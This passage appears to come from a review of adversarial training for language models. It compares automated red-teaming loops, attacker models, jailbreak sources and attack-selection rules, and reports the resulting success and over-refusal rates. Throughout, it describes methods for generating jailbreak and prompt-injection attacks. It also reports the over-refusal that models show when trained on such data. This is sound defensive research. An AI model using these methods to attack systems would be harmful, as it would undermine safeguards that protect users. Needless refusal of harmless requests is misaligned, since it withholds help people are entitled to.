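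A test on randomly sampled text would not have shown this improvement. At the strict threshold the team chose, every version of the classifier missed two or three of the 2,447 injuries in such text. Every version also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, so the added resistance to attacks did not come from rejecting more text.

The final classifier was still far from reliable. One contractor, taking 26 minutes per failure, could find about 18 in an eight-hour day. The failures that contractors found later were usually milder, with injuries that the text implied but didn't state. But the researchers used the tool themselves and found failures involving direct injury, so the contractors had not reached the limit of what a person could find.

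Attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier classifiers. Most of the remaining weaknesses had therefore been there from the start, and the nearly 19,000 training examples had not covered them. Ziegler and colleagues did not compare their full set of attacks with a random or reduced set, so their results show that collecting attacks is useful but not whether selecting them helps.

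### Extending a small set with imitations

If people write attacks slowly and paraphrases stay close to the originals, a developer could train a model to write new attacks in the style of the human ones. Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) did this in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, using the round 1 training data from Adversarial NLI. One generator learned to imitate the human statements. Another also used a small classifier to steer each word towards text with the intended label, and this generator often recombined phrases from different attacks.

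They then trained BERT on the human data plus the generated attacks. For comparison, they used TextFooler, a popular program that replaces influential words with similar ones. The table gives success rates for correctly labelled attacks on a BERT model trained on round 1.

| Generated attacks added | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 2 | Accuracy, round 3 | Attack success rate | Correct labels |
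|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% | | |
| TextFooler | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% | 98% | 51% |
| Imitation | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% | 87% | 39% |
| Steered imitation | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% | 88% | 78% |

TextFooler was the least useful of the three generators for training, even though it had the highest success rate and ranked above plain imitation on correct labels. This suggests that success rate is a poor basis for choosing a source of attacks, though three generators are too few to establish a general rule.

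Guessing gives 33% accuracy on this task, so the model only improved from about chance to somewhat above it on later rounds. On hate speech detection, the gains on later rounds were at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is within the uncertainty of three runs. Training on the imitations also reduced accuracy on ordinary inference questions. The later rounds were fixed test sets that people had written years earlier to attack other models. Sinha and colleagues did not ask anyone to attack the improved model.

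The paper reports that a generator needs only about 1,000 human examples to improve accuracy on later rounds. With 1,024 examples, plain imitation gave 36.5% accuracy on round 2 and 36.1% on round 3. But only the generator was limited to that many examples. The BERT model had already trained on all 16,946 human examples from round 1, so the experiment doesn't show that 1,000 human attacks are enough in total.

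### Human attacks on newer models

More recent projects also combine human and generated attacks. A practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) asks a language model for attacks in specific risk categories, and the generated attacks cover more topics than people do alone. He adds human-written attacks because he finds them more nuanced and sophisticated.

*Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE* (2026) describes an automated version of this approach. It starts from jailbreaks that people have used in practice, public test sets, internal findings and entries from hacking-style contests. The developers remove duplicates and set aside a test set before they generate variations and retrain a detector of malicious prompts. This order keeps variations of test prompts out of the training data, where they would make the detector look better than it is.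 *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) uses human-written jailbreaks only to test, alongside GCG, AutoDAN and plain harmful requests.

A developer who collects human attacks on a current model can repeat Kaushik and colleagues' comparison with little extra work by saving the failed attempts. For a language model, the failed attempts are harmful requests that it refused and harmless requests that the writer mistook for attacks. The developer could then train one copy of the model on the successful attacks and another on a random sample of the same size from all attempts. Comparing the two copies would show whether fooling the model is a good reason to keep an example.

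## Evidence from automated attacks on language models

The studies in this section date from 2023 to late 2026. They show fairly clearly that training on automated attacks makes models safer, but they give less evidence about which attacks to keep.

### Letting scores choose the training data

*MART* (Multi-round Automatic Red-Teaming; Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) described one of the first complete loops. The target model had 65 billion parameters and could follow instructions but had little safety training. The loop began with about 1,700 handwritten attack prompts. In each round, an attacker model wrote prompts similar to ones that had worked before, and the target replied. Two reward models, networks trained to predict human ratings, then scored each reply for safety and helpfulness.

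The scores determined which model would learn from a prompt. A low safety score meant the attack had worked, so the prompt went into the attacker's training data. If the reply scored well on both safety and helpfulness, the prompt and reply went into the target's training data. The target therefore learned mostly from attacks it had already resisted, whereas most repositories store attacks that succeeded. Developers don't have to write correct answers under this arrangement, because the target's own best replies serve as examples.

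In two of the rounds, a prompt that had succeeded against the target could still enter the target's training data, paired with a better reply. In the first round, Ge and colleagues also collected replies that the target wrote with an added safety instruction, and in the last round they sampled several replies to each prompt.

The table gives the share of replies that the safety reward model rated unsafe.

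| Test prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten attacks kept out of training | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Attacks from an Anthropic dataset | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| New prompts from the current attacker | | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

On the handwritten attacks, the rate of unsafe replies fell by 84.7% when the reward model scored them, but by only 53.7%, from 17.2% to 8.0%, when people judged them. The same reward model had chosen the training data, so the target may have learned to give replies that the reward model scored as safe but people did not. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the reward model also gave about half the human rate for ChatGPT and GPT-4, which had no part in this training. It may miss many of the failures of fairly safe models. On the Anthropic attacks the two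 measures were closer, with a fall of 74% by the reward model's scores and 60% by human judgment.

More than half of the improvement on the handwritten attacks came in the first round. Ge and colleagues stopped after the fourth round because only about a tenth of the new prompts still worked, which made it hard to collect enough training data.

The results also depended on the source of the attacks. GCG prompts drew the most harmful replies in the first round but lost much of their effect after the target was retrained once, and training on them did little to improve resistance to handwritten attacks. The weakest attacker tested saw examples of successful prompts but was never retrained, and training on its prompts improved the target least.

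Helpfulness fell by 3–4% between the first and fourth rounds on the researchers' own test questions, and barely changed on a public set. Neither set focused on harmless requests that look like attacks, so the tests could have missed some over-refusal.

### Attacking a model that keeps changing

Retraining the target during the search can also make the attacker more useful. An attacker that learns by reinforcement learning against an unchanging target tends to find one rewarding trick and repeat it. If the target learns to refuse that trick, the reward disappears and the attacker has to look for something else. Yun and colleagues built their method around this effect:

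1. Train the attacker for 1,000 steps, and add every prompt that passes the harm threshold to a shared store.
2. Have the target write a refusal to each stored prompt, under an instruction to refuse, and train it on those refusals.
3. Return the attacker to its original parameters, empty its own replay store, and start again.
4. After 5,000 steps in total, train an attacker to imitate the prompts in the shared store, and have it write 1,024 prompts for the final safety training.

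The target model goes through four intermediate retrainings. The final training does not rely on them, because a model trained on each batch in turn might be biased towards the latest one. The paper does not state the threshold for storing a prompt. In the tests, an attack counted as successful if the classifier put the probability of a harmful reply above 0.5.

Yun and colleagues compared this with the same attacker algorithm run against a target that never changed. Both versions made the same number of queries during the search and supplied 1,024 prompts for training. The table shows the defence rate (the share of attacks that failed), averaged over four target models and three runs.

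| Source of the test attacks | No safety training | Trained on attacks against an unchanging target | Trained on attacks against a changing target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker shown a few examples | 98.1% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Attacker fine-tuned on existing harmful prompts | 98.5% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Basic reinforcement learning | 7.9% | 93.4% | 100.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a novelty reward | 18.5% | 83.6% | 99.3% |
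| Same algorithm, unchanging target | 3.5% | 97.9% | 99.8% |
| Same algorithm, changing target | 11.3% | 71.9% | 99.6% |
| Average | 39.6% | 91.0% | 99.7% |

The overall averages, 91.00% and 99.71%, understate the difference because the first two attackers rarely succeeded even against untrained models. Over the other four attackers, the averages are 86.7% and 99.7%. The new method has an advantage in the last row, where the test attacks come from the same process that supplied its training data. All the test attacks were also stored, so the results do not show how well the finished models would resist an attacker trained against them.

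The two versions also differed sharply in how often their attacks succeeded against each other's defences. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, attacks developed against a changing target succeeded 31.28% of the time against the model trained on the other set. In the reverse direction, the rate was 0.07%. Yun and colleagues describe this as a ratio of about 440, but the lower rate is so close to zero that a few more successes would change the ratio greatly. The difference in percentage points is more informative. It was between 23 and 32 points on all four models, though individual runs varied widely.

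Retraining the target added 1 hour and 18 minutes to a search of 22 hours and 34 minutes, an increase of 5.76%. It took little time because the target trains only on short refusals, while training the attacker requires generating and judging replies throughout.

Yun and colleagues also used the prompts they had found against the 1.5-billion-parameter model to train nine other models, with up to 70 billion parameters. The defence rates of these models ranged from 97.5% to 99.4%. Training on prompts from the version with an unchanging target gave rates from 56.2% to 99.7%. Those prompts did slightly better than the first set on Llama 3.1 8B, but on five of the nine models they were no better than prompts from the attacker that had only seen a few examples. A developer may therefore be able to search for attacks on a small model and use them to train a large one, provided that the attacks are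 varied enough.

#### A second test of the moving target

*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker, a target and a judge in turn, and keeps a pool of successful attacks. It compares each new prompt with the pool by wording and meaning, and penalises the attacker for repeating itself. The target trains on prompts from the newest attacker and does not replay the stored attacks.

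They ran one test without the loop and another without the penalty. Without the loop, only the attacker trained. Variety is scored from 0 to 1. The last two columns show attack success on a weakly defended model and a better defended one.

| Attacker's training | Variety | Nemotron Nano 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop and repetition penalty | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| Loop only | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
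| Penalty only | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| Neither | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

The loop did far more for variety than the penalty. With neither, the attacker produced almost the same prompt every time. That prompt had the highest success rate on the weak model and practically none on the stronger one, so a builder who judged attackers by success on one easy target would have chosen the worst. (The text of the paper gives 2.8% where the table has 0.2%, but the attacker is poor against the stronger model either way.)

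The training also made the target safer. After ten rounds, the success rate of attacks against the 14-billion-parameter version had fallen from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests, while its general reasoning scores hardly changed. The target received a reward of 1 for a safe and helpful reply, 0 for a plain refusal and −1 for a harmful reply. The experiment did not include a version in which the target trained on stored attacks from the pool, so it does not show whether doing so would have helped further.

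Like Wallace and colleagues' experiment with human writers, both studies support searching for attacks against an up-to-date model. Neither study tests a rule for selecting which attacks to store. The methods they compare generated different candidates, so the gains could come entirely from a better supply of attacks and might appear under any reasonable storage rule.

### What ends up in the training set

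Yun and colleagues' attacker produced many differently worded prompts asking how to find somebody's home address when the target did not change. The embeddings of these prompts were fairly far apart, so the researchers sorted prompts into the 11 hazard categories that their classifier recognises and measured how often two prompts fell into different categories. The version with a changing target found attacks in six of the 11 categories, while the examples from each rival method fell into one. Variety rose with each round and levelled off after five, so further rounds of the same search might not have found attacks in the remaining categories.

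Some of the attacks were also ordinary questions. One prompt listed as a success was a question about the treatment of choice for tetanus. The model gave a normal medical answer, which the classifier counted as harmful under "specialized advice". Another prompt was a request for a strategy to keep other people out of your network. Training on prompts like these encourages over-refusal. Yun and colleagues checked the trained model on six tests of knowledge and reasoning and found no loss, but those tests do not measure over-refusal.

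The same risk applies to attacks that hide their purpose well. In *AutoRed*, Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) had a language model write prompts from the viewpoint of invented people, such as engineers and pharmacists, without starting from a list of harmful requests. They tested an initial batch on six small models and trained another model, the verifier, to predict from a prompt alone how many of the six would reply harmfully. The verifier could then score new prompts from 0 to 6 without querying the six models. They kept 820 prompts that scored 6 and 6,342 that scored 5, and sent low-scoring prompts back for rewriting.

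When asked whether the prompts that scored 5 could lead to harmful answers, GPT-4o flagged 90% of them, Claude 3.5 flagged 74% and DeepSeek's chat model only 10%. Diao and colleagues conclude that the danger is hard to recognise. That is probably true of many of the prompts, but others may be legitimate technical questions that their judge, Llama Guard 2, misclassified. The score can't be used to distinguish the two groups because it depends on the same judge.

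Adding harmless prompts to the training data can reduce over-refusal. In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) mixed their attacks with general instructions and FalseReject, a dataset used to counter over-refusal. The trained model wrongly refused 10% of safe prompts on XSTest. A model trained without FalseReject wrongly refused 19%, but scored 99% rather than 97% on one safety benchmark.

### How close the studies come to a test of selection

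Diao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on a random 2,000 of the prompts with a score of 5, each paired with a refusal, plus 7,000 general instructions. Attack success on the prompts with a score of 6 fell from 70.4% to 0.4%. These prompts came from the same generator, so the test was easy. On three sets from other sources, the results were mixed:

| Test attacks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM, which hides requests in tasks such as completing code | 44.6% | 19.4% |
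| CodeChameleon, which encrypts requests | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| BeaverTails, plain harmful questions | 1.6% | 0.1% |

A random sample was enough to produce a large change, but it was drawn from prompts that had already passed a strict filter. Diao and colleagues did not train another model on unfiltered prompts or on all 6,342. Prompts with higher scores succeeded against more of the large models in their tests. It remains unclear whether those prompts also make better training data, and the results on human attacks are a reason for doubt.

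Liang and colleagues tested a method closer to a selection rule. Their system builds each attack from a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic, and sends it to a language model and to the reward model that would guide that model's training. If the language model gives a harmful reply, the prompt goes into its training data. If the reward model gives a harmful reply a high score, the case goes into the reward model's training data. They repair the reward model first so that it does not reward the behaviour they are trying to remove.

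After a warm-up period in which every component has an equal chance, the system favours those that have worked. A component with weight $w$ gets the new weight

$$w' = \min\left(w\left(1 + 0.2\,\frac{s_{\text{judge}}}{5} + 0.2\min\left(\frac{s_{\text{rm}}}{40},\,1\right)\right),\ 0.15\right)$$

where $s_{\text{judge}}$ is the judge's harm score, from 0 to 5, and $s_{\text{rm}}$ is the reward model's score for the reply. The biggest possible increase is 40%, for a reply that is fully harmful and that the reward model likes. A persona with a 2% chance of selection would rise to 2.8%, before the system rescales the weights to add up to 1. The cap of 0.15 stops one component from taking over, and the system also raises the weight of the wider category so that related components get a chance.

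With this weighting, the trained model replied safely to 97% of StrongREJECT prompts and 95% of HarmBench prompts. With equal chances throughout, the figures were 91% and 88%. General knowledge was the same in both cases. The comparison supports using scores to steer the search, as Faro and colleagues found with puzzles. It doesn't isolate the effect of choosing which attacks to keep, because the two searches generated different attacks and Liang and colleagues do not say whether the two training sets were the same size. The comparison also leaves out over-refusal.

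To compare sources of attacks, they collected 3,000 successful prompts from their own system and 3,000 from each of three earlier ones, then trained only the language model on each set, using the same method. The model trained on their own prompts replied safely to 86% of HarmBench requests, compared with 81–83% for the others, and had the lowest rate of wrong refusals, at 9% compared with 13–19%. In a separate test, training on 2,000 examples from their system gave a better HarmBench result (91%) than training on 10,800 from a general safety dataset (88%). Attacks aimed at the model's current weaknesses can evidently be more useful than a larger general collection, though the 2,000 examples were not drawn from that collection.

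In *ReSI*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) choose the source of attacks as part of the training loop. In each round, up to three attack systems search for weaknesses in the current model. The researchers keep an attack only if a judge gives the model's reply the maximum score of 5, and they remove exact duplicates. They then test combinations of source and training method in short trials, using 512 attacks from each source, and run at most two combinations in full. They replace the current model only if the new one is safer and loses no more than three percentage points on harmless requests and on following instructions.

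The choice of which attacks to train on can rest on noisy results. Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on attacks from each of three sources, using the same method and budget. On a test of 50 requests that try to hijack the model's reasoning, attacks succeeded 16% of the time (8 of 50) after training on the best source and 30% (15 of 50) after training on either of the others. The difference is about 1.7 standard errors, so chance could explain it. When they expanded the chosen set from 1,022 examples to 4,092, the success rate on the same test rose to 26%. The mix of examples and the length of training had also changed, so the larger set may not have caused the increase. A further stage of reinforcement learning reduced the rate to 4%.

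That later stage selects prompts by a rule much like learnability. The model writes eight replies to each candidate prompt, and the trainer keeps the prompt only if some replies earn the reward and others do not. An attack that works with probability $p$ is kept with probability $1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$, which is 99% for an attack that works half the time and 34% for one that works 95% of the time. An attack that always works is never kept, but Zheng and colleagues usually run supervised training first, which can weaken such an attack enough for the later stage to use it.

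The six methods keep very different things:

| Study | What the target trains on | What it mostly leaves out | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | Attacks it answered safely and helpfully | Attacks that beat it | Score thresholds, type of attacker |
| Yun and colleagues | 1,024 imitations of stored successes | Prompts below the harm threshold | Whether the target changes during the search |
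| Tan and colleagues | Prompts from the newest attacker | Older attacks | The loop and the repetition penalty |
| Diao and colleagues | A random 2,000 high-scoring prompts | Prompts with lower scores | Training or no training |
| Liang and colleagues | Prompts that drew harmful replies | Prompts it refused | How the search picks components, source of attacks |
| Zheng and colleagues | Attacks with the highest harm grade | Lower grades and exact duplicates | Source of attacks, training method |

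None of the main experiments compared a model trained on a selected set of attacks with one trained on a random set of the same size from the same pool. Ge and colleagues ran a similar comparison when they varied the safety threshold from 0.4 to 0.9 and the helpfulness threshold from 0 to 0.6. The best values were 0.8 and 0.4, but results were fairly stable across the range, and admitting more data did not always help. A stricter threshold changes both the quality and the quantity of the data, so these effects may have cancelled out. For a builder, the exact threshold probably deserves less effort than the supply of attacks.

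### Resistance to unfamiliar attacks

Zheng and colleagues also ran the most demanding test in this group, using an attack called X-Teaming. Several models plan a conversation and adapt it to the target's replies, with up to ten plans of seven turns each. They did not use X-Teaming in training or to choose between versions. The table gives attack success rates and includes *MAGIC*, which stores no attacks for replay, as a comparison. The last two columns show how many harmless XSTest requests the model answered in full.

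| Model | X-Teaming, before | X-Teaming, after | X-Teaming, *MAGIC* | Harmless, before | Harmless, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 80.5% | 17.0% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 98.8% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 100.0% | 27.7% | 78.6% | 96.0% | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.7% | 37.7% | 97.5% | 96.4% | 98.4% |
| Safin-1 | 64.8% | 43.4% | Not tested | 88.4% | 85.6% |

The attacks' average success rate fell from 86.0% to 31.5%. Four leading models tested for comparison, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude Opus 5, had rates of 56.7% to 84.9%. Training on several kinds of attack can therefore improve resistance to a kind not included in the training, without necessarily making the model refuse more. Attacks still succeed often enough that a persistent attacker would usually get through.

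A lasting store does not appear to be the main reason for these gains. The selected version of Qwen was trained without replaying earlier safety data and did as well as any model in the table. Examples from earlier training made up 44% of Ministral's second round and 20% of DeepSeek's third. Zheng and colleagues did not repeat these rounds without replay. *MAGIC* matched their result on Qwen, but the resulting model answered only 92% of the harmless requests. *MAGIC* did much worse on the other two models.

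The figures come from single runs. The tests for hijacked reasoning and for harmless requests overlapped with the tests used to choose between versions, so their results are probably slightly too favourable. All the attack success rates count only replies with a harm grade of 5. In Wan and colleagues' comparison with human labels, this cut-off missed most of the real successes, so the true rates may be higher both before and after training.

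Each loop ended after one to three accepted rounds, when no further version passed the checks. Liang and colleagues saw a similar slowdown, with their system causing failures on 63.5% of attempts against the original model and 4.3% against the repaired one. The remaining failures mostly involved ambiguous requests, and they argue that removing these failures would cause more over-refusal. But the search against the repaired model used the same framework as the first, which they acknowledge does not cover GCG suffixes, long conversations or tool use.

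### From large teams to automated attackers

In developers' early programmes, people wrote the attacks. According to Ge and colleagues, Anthropic used more than 100 crowdworkers to collect 42,000 attack prompts for the first version of Claude. Meta's programme for Llama 2-Chat involved more than 350 people and produced 14 batches of prompts over several months. Meta's programme still gave better results than four automated rounds. People judged 4.2% of Llama 2-Chat 70B's replies to the handwritten attacks unsafe, compared with 8.0% for Ge and colleagues' model. The two models also differed in many other ways, including the amount of other safety training.

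Automated attackers have since become much stronger. Zheng and colleagues cite GPT-Red, a 2026 system trained by self-play, which found prompt-injection weaknesses in GPT models up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI also trains its browser agent against an automated attacker and prioritizes the agent's current failures. The experiments with changing targets support training against a current attacker. They provide much less support for prioritizing current failures, because none of them held the supply of attacks constant and changed only which ones the model trained on.
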